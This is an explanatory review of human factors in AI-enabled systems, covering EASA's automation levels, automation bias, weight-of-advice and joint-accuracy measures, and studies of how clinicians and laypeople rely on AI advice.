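# Human factors in AI-enabled systems: users, interfaces and automated decisions

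## What human factors means and who the users of AI systems are

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of how people work with machines and how to design for what people can and cannot do. Its practitioners, many of them psychologists and engineers, apply knowledge of attention, memory, perception and fatigue to the design of equipment, down to the shape of a lever or the layout of a menu. Mistakes in such details can cause great harm. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, blame the false warning of an incoming ballistic missile sent across Hawaii on a poorly designed interface whose drop-down menus did not clearly separate one option from another.

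An AI-enabled system is a product or service in which a trained model produces a recommendation, a decision or an action. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, took the phrase from DNV, the assurance company where most of them work. DNV defines it more broadly, as anything that contains or relies on an AI component. The word "system" matters for human factors because a model reaches people only through a screen, an alarm or a working routine, any of which can undermine good output or compensate for bad output.

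Human factors developed around military aviation. *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*, a 2025 submission from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), states that the profession is over 80 years old and has studied automated systems for over 40 years. Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, was one of the field's founders. In 1947 he and a colleague analysed 460 accounts of pilots' errors with aircraft controls to find what had contributed to them. In 1951 he edited an 84-page report on air navigation and traffic control, which is best remembered for one page of 11 statements comparing people with the machines of the day.

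*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list in full. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns in either, improvising, storing very large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding fast, applying great force smoothly, doing routine tasks over and over, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

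Part of the list is now out of date. The 1951 report gave people the advantage in long-term storage of very large amounts of information and in perceiving patterns. Machines are now better at such storage, and software can perceive patterns well enough to pick out tumours in scans. Fitts and his co-authors had warned that they could not foresee what machines people might build.

Later critics objected to the comparison itself. Read literally, the list means a designer should give each task to whichever side does it better, as if the rest of the job would stay the same. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, whose objections de Winter and Dodou recount, argued that people and computers don't have fixed strengths, since a new machine creates new human strengths and weaknesses. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains which tasks people have automated, not as a design manual. The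 two positions are compatible, because the list predicts fairly well which tasks a machine will get but not what the person's remaining job will be like.

### Four stages and four levels

Most later work builds on a model of that remaining job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, start from the observation that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. They divide a task into four stages that correspond to stages in human thinking, and a machine can take over each one to a low or a high degree. In a hospital triage tool, which helps to decide which emergency patients need a doctor first, gathering information means pulling the patient's pulse, oxygen level, age and complaint into one record. Analysing it means turning the record into a risk score. Choosing means selecting a priority category,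 and acting means moving the patient up the queue and paging a doctor.

The level of automation is how much of the work, from gathering information to acting, the machine does without a person. A tool that is highly automated at the first two stages but does nothing at the last two is called decision support. It advises a person, who makes the decision.

Researchers judge such a division of labour largely by its effects on the person, including workload, situation awareness and deskilling. Workload is the demand that a task makes on attention and effort. Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. Improving one of these can worsen another. A nurse who no longer takes each pulse by hand has less to do, but may also know less about who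 is getting worse in the waiting room.

Regulators need coarser categories. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its classification of AI on the four stages in its March 2024 guidance. That version began at Level 1. Level 0 appears in the version that EASA (2026) presented to the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific in September. EASA's own examples come from the cockpit, and the household examples in the table are only illustrations.

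| Level | What the machine does | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision | A phone tags stored photographs overnight |
| 1: assistance | Supports a person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | A navigation app proposes a route and the driver chooses |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts while a person oversees it and can step in | A car parks itself while the driver watches, ready to brake |
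| 3: advanced automation | Decides and acts with little or no human intervention at the time | A robot vacuum cleaner works in an empty flat and messages the owner if it gets stuck |

The upper levels differ in authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. At Level 2A the person keeps full authority, so a pilot, for example, can abort an automatic landing that the system has decided to continue. At Level 2B the person keeps part of that authority, as with a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a lone human pilot and renegotiates them in ordinary language. At Level 3A a person might supervise a fleet of drones and step in only to end one drone's flight after an alert. At Level 3B no end user is present. In June EASA (2026) released a draft that extends the guidance to Level 3, with comments due by 12 August.

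Two of EASA's rules also matter outside aviation. A system is classified at the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and its level does not change while the system runs. A triage tool that only displays scores during the day but reorders the queue by itself at night is therefore a Level 2 system at all times, and its assessment has to cover what it does at night.

### Five people around one triage tool

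A level describes the relation between the machine and one end user, the person who works with its output. Most systems involve several kinds of people, and each relates to the same triage tool differently.

The nurse reads the score dozens of times in a shift, with the patient in front of her. The doctor sees fewer scores and has the authority to overrule them, often using information that the tool lacked. The manager sets the threshold above which the tool raises an alert but may never see individual scores. The engineer updates the model, perhaps from another city, and knows its error rates but is unfamiliar with the ward. The patient supplies the data and is affected by the result, but may not know that the tool exists.

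The manager's role is easy to overlook. Suppose 200 people arrive in a day and 10 of them are about to deteriorate. With the threshold at 70, the tool flags 12 patients, 6 of them correctly. If the manager lowers the threshold to 50, the tool flags 40 patients, 9 of them correctly. The change catches three more patients but adds 25 false alarms, although the model is the same. A nurse who has seen 31 false alarms by evening will respond differently to the next alert than she did when there were six.

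Bach and colleagues count as users only those who interact directly with the system, such as a radiologist who gets help in finding tumours. By that definition, the nurse and the doctor are users, while the manager, the engineer and the patient are stakeholders, a wider term for anyone who builds, buys, runs, uses or is affected by the system. EASA lists a different set of people, those who need explanations of an AI system: its developers, the authorities that approve it, the people who operate it, and those who analyse afterwards what it did, such as accident investigators. Passengers, aviation's closest equivalent to the patient with a score, are on neither list.

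### How users differ

The nurse's job title does not determine how she will use the tool. Bach and colleagues say that the quality of the interaction can vary between users and settings even when the system is the same. They also warn that the users whom developers imagine or simulate may differ from the actual users. They advise a hospital buying a tool for reading scans to check first whether its radiologists resemble the ones the developers had in mind.

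Four differences among users need separate attention because a remedy for one does little for the others. Knowledge of the subject lets an experienced nurse suspect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whatever score the system gives. The same nurse may lack knowledge of the system, and not know that the developers trained the model only on adults. HFES points out that users are generally not the people who built the system and so are less likely to understand the limits of its training. It wants developers to retrain users after every update, since an update can change behaviour that users had learned to predict. More knowledge of the system does not always help. Kahn and colleagues cite behavioural research in which people with no knowledge of a technology tended to fear and reject it, while slight familiarity made people overconfident about what it could do.

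Habits are things a user does without deciding to. For example, one nurse may habitually look at the patient before the system's score, while another looks at the score first. The order probably matters because, according to HFES, people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation and then gather evidence for or against it instead of forming an independent view.

The fourth difference is circumstance, which includes language, disability and time pressure. A colour-coded score is of little use to a colour-blind nurse. A patient who does not share the nurse's language gives a less complete history, and the tool uses that history in its calculation. Under time pressure, people rely on rules of thumb. Bach and colleagues consider these efficient for experienced people in simple, familiar situations but a source of bias elsewhere. Circumstances can change by the hour, so the same person's needs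 may differ within a single shift.

When such a difference leads to trouble, specialists prefer the term use error, which means an action or failure to act by a user that produces a result the designer did not intend. The term does not assign blame. Modes produce many such errors. A mode is a machine state that determines how the machine responds to a given input. For example, a pulse of 130 is alarming in a triage tool's adult mode but unremarkable in its infant mode, so a nurse who has not noticed which mode is active will misread a correct score. Another weak point is the takeover, when a person must resume a task that the machine was doing. This happens, for instance, when the tool crashes and the nurse has to rank a full waiting room by hand.

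### Following too much and too little

Trust is how users feel about a machine's output, and reliance is what they do with it. A nurse may distrust a system's score but follow it anyway because she has no time to question it. Bach and colleagues found that studies in safety-critical industries most often measure subjective things, such as users' perceptions, trust and attitudes. A finding about trust in this literature is therefore not necessarily a finding about behaviour.

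Automation bias means favouring a machine's output over other evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example when a tool does not flag a man with chest pain and nobody examines him. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction, for example by sending a patient with blue lips to the waiting room because the score is low. Neither form requires AI. In Kahn and colleagues' starkest example, the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters based on output from a faulty accounting system. Those who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong.

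Complacency, which is related to automation bias, is reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right. It concerns attention over time, whereas automation bias concerns how a person weighs evidence. Complacency makes automation bias more likely, because a nurse who has stopped checking will not come across the evidence that contradicts the score.

The opposite failure, under-reliance, is to ignore a good system. Kahn and colleagues cite a case from 1988, when a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its AEGIS air-defence system had identified correctly. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose that the triage tool sorts 100 patients into urgent and not urgent and gets 90 right. A nurse who always follows it makes 10 errors. Her colleague overrules it 20 times, correcting 6 of its errors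 but adding 14 of his own, and ends up with 18 errors in total.

### Where the causes lie

Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sort the causes of automation bias into three groups, only one of which concerns the individual user. User factors are a person's knowledge, experience and confidence in themselves and in the system. Technical design covers the system as a whole, its interface and the feedback it gives. Organisation covers the rules, training and procedures that shape how people use the system. The researchers illustrate the groups with Tesla drivers, the contrasting cockpits of Boeing and Airbus, and two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS.

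One missed patient in the triage example could come from any of the three. The nurse may believe that the score is valid for infants, the screen may show the same grey box for "low risk" and for "not calculated", or the hospital may demand a written justification from anyone who overrides the score but not from anyone who follows it. Kahn and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each group: qualification standards for users, a consistent design philosophy, and regular review of policies as the technology changes. They also name the task itself as a further layer. Its difficulty, time limits and stress can strengthen or weaken the bias, but their study does not cover it.

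The framework sorts causes into groups, and its evidence is a handful of accidents chosen to illustrate them. These accidents show that each kind of cause exists, but not how common it is or how much of an accident it explains. The groups also overlap. If a nurse does not know about the infant mode because somebody cut the training session a year earlier, her lack of knowledge is both a user factor and an organisational one.

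## How people combine their own judgement with a machine's advice

A nurse who uses a triage tool has to reconcile her own opinion with the tool's advice. For example, when a man arrives with stomach pain, she has to decide whether he needs a doctor within the hour. She thinks he can wait, but then the tool rates him "urgent". She compares the two assessments, perhaps takes his pulse again, and enters a final answer. Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the person as the judge and the machine as the advisor.

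In most experiments on how people use AI advice, participants give an answer first and can revise it after seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies and found this order in 20 of them. Without that first answer, a researcher can't tell whether the advice changed the person's answer or the person would have agreed with it anyway.

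### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Say the nurse expects the man to spend 4 days in hospital, the tool predicts 10, and she settles on 6. Her weight of advice is (6 − 4) / (10 − 4), or about 0.33. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she averaged the two estimates, and 1 that she adopted the tool's figure. If the tool had also predicted 4 days, the formula would divide by zero, so cases of exact agreement drop out of the data.

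People usually adjust their judgement too little in response to human advice. They typically shift about a third of the way towards an advisor's view when averaging the two views would be more accurate, according to a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026).

Weight of advice does not measure whether a person was right to move toward the advice. The nurse's weight of advice is 0.33 whether the man stays 10 days or goes home after 4, although she should have moved further in the first case and not at all in the second.

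### Right and wrong answers: four cases

A yes/no question leaves no room for moving part of the way. The nurse keeps her answer or drops it, and the effect on accuracy depends on who was right to begin with. There are four possibilities:

- Confirmation: both are right.
- Correction: the user is wrong and the machine is right, so she gains by giving way.
- Misdirection: the user is right and the machine is wrong, so she loses by giving way.
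- Shared error: both are wrong. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so they agree, and the user sees no reason to think again.

Four quantities are enough to work out how accurate a user and a machine will be together: the machine's accuracy (*a*), the user's accuracy alone (*h*), the chance that a wrong user accepts right advice (*g*), and the chance that a right user gives way to wrong advice (*b*). This holds if users keep their answer when the machine agrees with it, and if the two err independently, so that a nurse, for example, is no more or less likely to be wrong about a patient when the machine is wrong.

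The machine is right with probability *a*. In that event the final answer is right if the user was already right (*h*) or if she was wrong and accepted the correction, (1 − *h*)*g*. The machine is wrong with probability 1 − *a*. Then the final answer is right only if the user was right and held on, *h*(1 − *b*). Adding the two branches gives the joint accuracy:

T = a[h + (1 − h)g] + (1 − a)h(1 − b)

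In an invented example, a machine is right 80% of the time. A novice working alone is right 60% of the time, accepts 90% of the machine's corrections and follows 70% of its misdirections. An expert working alone is right 90% of the time, accepts only 40% of the corrections and follows 10% of the misdirections. Over 1,000 questions, the cases divide as follows.

| Case | Novice: questions | Novice: right in the end | Expert: questions | Expert: right in the end |
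|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 480 | 480 | 720 | 720 |
| Correction | 320 | 288 | 80 | 32 |
| Misdirection | 120 | 36 | 180 | 162 |
| Shared error | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 804 (80.4%) | 1,000 | 914 (91.4%) |

With the machine's advice, the novice scores 20.4 percentage points higher than she does alone, but barely higher than the 80% the machine would have scored without her. The expert improves by only 1.4 points. If they had settled every disagreement with the machine correctly, the novice would have scored 92% and the expert 98%.

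The table also shows when, in general, a pair is worth having. The pair beats the user alone if she accepts more corrections than misdirections, as the expert does (32 against 18). It beats the machine alone if she rejects more bad advice than good, as the novice does (36 against 32).

Average scores don't show what happens on the 200 questions where the machine is wrong. On those questions, the novice's accuracy falls from 60% without the advice to 18% with it, and the expert's falls from 90% to 81%. A hospital might accept these losses in accuracy if the machine's errors were spread thinly over all patients. But if the errors were concentrated among infants, the novice with the tool would be a danger to them, even though her overall score had risen by 20 points.

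### When the errors overlap

Assuming that people and machines make errors independently probably overstates the benefit of combining their judgements. A patient with unusual symptoms is hard for the nurse and probably hard for the tool, and a model that learned from nurses' past decisions would tend to repeat their mistakes. If the same expert and machine, each as accurate as before, are both wrong on 80 questions instead of 20, the corrections fall from 80 to 20 and the misdirections from 180 to 120. She now accepts 8 corrections and 12 misdirections, and the pair scores 89.6%, slightly worse than she does alone.

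To predict how well its staff and the tool will do together, a hospital therefore needs to know how often they fail on the same patients, as well as how accurate each is alone. The formula also treats *g* and *b* as fixed, although a nurse who has just watched the tool make a silly mistake may well resist its next piece of advice, good or bad.

### Do pairs beat the better partner?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the results using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations. On the outcomes measured, pairs did better on average than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than whichever partner was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence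 interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46, but where the AI outperformed people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. If the errors were independent, pairs that always chose the correct answer when either the person or the AI had it would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, so the pairs came much closer to the best possible score on the birds.

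Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, because someone who is right about hotel reviews 55% of the time, barely better than chance, has little basis for deciding whether to overrule a machine that is right 73% of the time.

The type of task mattered too. Tasks in which people chose among fixed options, about 85% of the data, showed a loss of 0.27. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but that gain could be chance because it is based on only 34 results. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the cases, the person made the final decision after input from the AI. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

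The headline figure of −0.23 predicts little about any particular system because the experiments differed so much. The baseline is also hard to beat, since picking the better of two measured averages favours whichever side had a lucky sample. This matters when the two are close.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They point out that pairs reliably beat both partners when somebody combines independent human and machine judgements statistically, but that combining them yourself is a skill, and this is where the difficulty arises. Their re-analysis of the same 74 papers showed that the typical study had one session, a median of 30 questions, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback. Pairs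 tended to beat the better partner in those studies (+0.12) and to fall short in the studies without feedback (−0.17).

Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues put the probability that feedback is associated with better results at 84%. No study in the set deliberately varied feedback, so those that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The objection is a strong argument about what the experiments left out, but weak evidence that feedback would fix the problem. It also applies to the triage nurse, who may never learn what happened to the man with stomach pain.

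The 2024 data came mostly from older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. As before, pairs did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments removed. Gains over people alone were larger in smaller experiments, so the 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

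The shortfall rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the studies didn't test the AI alone. Most of this literature therefore can't show whether people improved on what the AI could do by itself. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers treat this as something to test in future experiments, since they examined many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. Their checks on the agents' work were also small, covering 30 papers at each stage.

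Law or ethics may require a person to be involved in a decision, whatever the effect on accuracy. The relevant comparison is then between the person using the machine's advice and the person alone. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* that evaluators also ask whether people keep their autonomy and whether anyone can trace who contributed what.

### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

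The joint-accuracy formula does not account for users who decline to answer. For a nurse, "I'm not sure, let's ask the doctor" is often the best answer. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five online experiments with 3,132 participants to test how AI advice affects people's use of that option.

All participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants could ask the model directly, while in the others they saw answers it had given earlier. In the last three experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know".

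| Experiment | Participants | How the advice appeared | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | On request, recorded | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | On request, recorded; participants rated their confidence | 17% (21% with money at stake) | 1% (2%) |
| 3 | 843 | On request, recorded; reminder of the stakes at each question | 32% (41%) | 2% (8%) |
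| 4 | 853 | Automatically, recorded | 35% (39%) | 1% (7%) |

Without money at stake, participants were right 27.5% of the time on their own and 9.2% of the time with the AI. Since the advice was nearly always wrong, these figures give a rough estimate of *b*. People accepted the machine's answer in about two thirds of the cases they would have got right alone, close to the 70% for the invented novice. The estimate compares separate groups of people, and some of those with the AI may never have formed an opinion of their own.

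Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, and far fewer people in that experiment declined to answer in the first place, perhaps because asking for a confidence rating encouraged guessing. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combined the fall from 44% to 3% with the rise in confidence, although they come from different experiments.

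Small stakes helped a little. Participants with money at risk asked for advice less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in experiment 3), and the accuracy of those with the AI rose from between 7% and 11% to between 14% and 17%, still well below the accuracy of people without AI. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that stakes would make people more willing to decline and that AI would weaken this effect. The prediction about AI failed in all three experiments. Where stakes did raise the share of people who declined, the increase was similar with and without the AI.

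Capraro told IBM Think, a company news site, that the behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether", in contrast to the partial shift people make towards human advisors. The comparison is imperfect, because the usual shift of a third of the way towards the advice applies to people who start with their own estimate. Many of these participants had no idea what colour the turtle in an Italian cartoon was, so they had no first opinion to keep.

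The choice of questions also limits the result. All six concern one kind of trivia, chosen because the model failed on it. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three better-known models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got one question wrong, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often got the others right. A person who asks a good chatbot about a football kit is therefore usually right to believe it, and the participants, who never saw the model's name, had little reason to expect a less accurate one.

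Whether it is sensible to follow an AI's advice depends on what a person could have known beforehand. Marcoccia and colleagues instead argue that following the advice can't count as sensible delegation because it was usually wrong. Their experiments are good evidence that people given an AI's answer are less likely to say "I don't know", even when they didn't ask for the answer and using it costs them a little money. They are weaker evidence that people were foolish to take the answer. Nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM Think reported on it.

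### Why acceptance rates and trust questionnaires mislead

How often staff accept a tool's advice does not show whether they use it well, although organisations often look at this first. Suppose two novices, each right 60% of the time alone, use the invented machine described earlier, which is right 80% of the time. Each disagrees with the machine on 440 questions in 1,000 and gives way on 220 of them, so both end up agreeing with it 78% of the time. The first novice gives way only when the machine is right, and scores 82%. The second gives way on all 120 questions where the machine is wrong and on 100 where it is right, and scores 58%, which is worse than having no machine.

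A better measure needs the first answer, the advice, the final answer and the truth. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies took this approach, using two measures introduced in 2023. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines relative AI reliance as the proportion of cases in which people switch from a wrong first answer to right advice, which corresponds to *g*. Relative self-reliance is the proportion in which people keep a right answer against wrong advice, or 1 − *b*. In the example, the two novices score 69% and 31% on the first measure, and 100% and 0% on the second.

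Researchers do not agree on these measures. Another 10 of the 22 studies used an older scheme, in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, whatever the person thought at first. A nurse who had already reached the same wrong answer as the tool therefore counts as over-relying on it, even though it did not influence her. The remaining two studies looked at the technology's influence. They use "beneficial over-reliance" for dropping a wrong answer in favour of right advice, which the other schemes treat as appropriate. Rates of over-reliance from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

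Judging each decision by its outcome can make a rational user look over-reliant. Suppose a novice disagrees with the machine in 440 cases, the machine is right in 320 of them, and she cannot tell which. Her best policy is to follow the machine every time. She will then accept all 120 wrong recommendations, and a researcher who counts them will diagnose severe over-reliance, although she did the best she could. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability of following the advice, separates it from the ability to tell when the advice is good, and uses a rational decision-maker facing the same task as its benchmark. A user who follows the advice too rarely needs to know how good the machine is, while one who can't tell its good advice from its bad needs better information about each case.

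How people use a machine's advice is easier to measure in a laboratory than in a hospital. Experimenters know the correct answer and can require participants to give their own answer before seeing the advice, though this probably makes them think harder than they would at work. Hospital records usually contain the machine's score and the final decision, from which researchers can calculate only an acceptance rate. A weakness of the laboratory studies is that 20 of the 22 used laypeople or crowd workers, often on unfamiliar tasks.

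Trust questionnaires are even easier to run but less informative. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Some studies ask instead about future behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial tasks, measured "intended reliance", participants' stated willingness to rely on the system for later decisions. This is a reasonable question, but the answers do not show whether the same people would catch the system's mistakes.

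Lower trust does not by itself lead to better decisions. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau ran two image-classification experiments in which the AI's advice got worse as the task went on. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from their research centre, TRR 318, reports that urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

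## How professional skill and experience change the result

A common claim is that novices gain the most from AI at work and follow most of its mistakes, while experts gain little and resist its errors. The invented novice and expert fitted this pattern only because the example assumed it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) trace part of the idea to the theory of technology dominance, which Arnold and colleagues proposed in 1998. The theory predicts that people with little experience of a task will rely too heavily on a decision aid. In 2005, Dreiseitl and Binder found that less experienced doctors were indeed more likely to change a diagnosis when a support system disagreed with them.

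Later experiments suggest that experience protects people from some wrong advice, though far from all of it. They give much weaker support to the claim that novices gain more overall.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

The largest effects come from breast X-rays. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The 11 inexperienced readers had an average of five months of experience, according to Diagnostic Imaging, and the most experienced group averaged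 more than 15 years, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested the effect of false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's blood vessels) on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Readers | Mammograms graded correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms graded correctly, suggestion wrong | False-alarm scans rated unremarkable, no AI | The same scans, with the AI's false alarm |
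|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the suggested mammogram grade was right, the three groups of readers did almost equally well. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced readers got more than half of those images wrong.

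The benefit of experience therefore depends on how often the machine errs. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the last 40 images, these figures imply overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced and 71% for the very experienced. If 5% are wrong, the gap shrinks from 9.5 points to under 4. A hospital that tests a very accurate tool on ordinary cases may see little difference between its juniors and seniors, and wrongly conclude that both are equally safe when the tool fails.

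Neither experiment gives a reliable estimate of how often this happens in a clinic. A system that is right 10 times in a row and then wrong almost a third of the time is unusual. The aneurysm percentages come from 30 readings per group, made by three people, so the very experienced readers' complete steadiness could easily depend on which three took part.

### Twenty-eight pathology experts

Rosbach and colleagues studied mostly experienced participants. They recruited 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other member of pathology staff, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. Participants looked at images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Pathologists do this by eye because counting takes too long. The estimate matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. For direct DNA sequencing the threshold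 is 25%, and a sample below it may give a falsely reassuring result.

Each participant estimated 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they estimated the same 20 images with the AI's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a 10-second countdown. The researchers had trained the AI, a working cell detector, on one collection of breast-cancer images and applied it to images from three collections, one of them of bowel cancer. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

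On average, the experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI. Working alone, they missed the true percentage by 13.6 points without the countdown and by 15.3 points with it. With the AI, they missed by 11.7 and 12.2 points. However, everyone did the unaided round first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images a second time.

The results are less favourable at the 25% threshold, which decides whether a test is reliable. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. An expert's estimates can therefore move closer to the truth on average while more of them fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

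Those 38 cases are the paper's 7% rate of automation bias. The rate is calculated over all 560 estimates, which lowers it because in many of them the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If the AI had contradicted a correct expert 140 times, for example, experts would have given way in 27% of those cases. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%, which suggests that the result is not specific to pathology. The AI may not have caused all 38 cases, however. An expert who puts a borderline image at 27% one week may well put it at 23% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

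Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. In those cases, the final answers were off by an average of 27.8 points under pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, the gap could be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that experts relied on the AI more when hurried. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a measure that equals weight of advice whenever a person moves part of the way towards the AI's answer. A countdown on each image is a poor imitation of the pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of specimens waiting.

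The researchers sorted participants into four bands of experience (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15). Reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up, or 0.18 from the bottom band to the top. Only two people were in the bottom band, so the study provides little evidence about real novices. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance. For confidence while using the AI, reliance was 0.08 higher for each point. This could be because confident users follow the AI more or because moving towards its answer makes people feel confident, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

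Rosbach and colleagues point out that a veteran who discounts the AI's mistakes may discount its good advice too. They also split the estimates by the quality of the advice. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 in the final answer when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but the split probably exaggerates this. A first estimate that was far off by bad luck would have tended to improve on a second attempt anyway, and so to move towards good advice.

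### Do weaker readers gain more?

Regression to the mean may explain part of the belief that the least skilled professionals gain most from AI tools. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists each read 10 X-rays. One has a bad day and makes four mistakes, and the other makes two. A hospital then gives both of them an AI tool that has no effect on their accuracy, and each makes three mistakes on the next 10. The radiologist who looked weaker seems to have improved with the tool, and the one who looked stronger seems to have got worse, but only their luck has changed.

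Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data from 140 radiologists who gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that a chest X-ray showed each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lung. To avoid creating a misleading link between skill and gain, the researchers measured each radiologist's unaided skill on one set of patients and the gain from AI on another. When they used the same patients for both measurements for comparison, poor unaided performance was strongly linked to large gains. With separate patients, the link was no longer statistically significant.

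The radiologists differed in how they responded to the AI. With it, one radiologist's average error rose by 1.3 points, while another's fell by 1.4. Without it, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6 to 14 points. After a correction for measurement noise, the half that responded best improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

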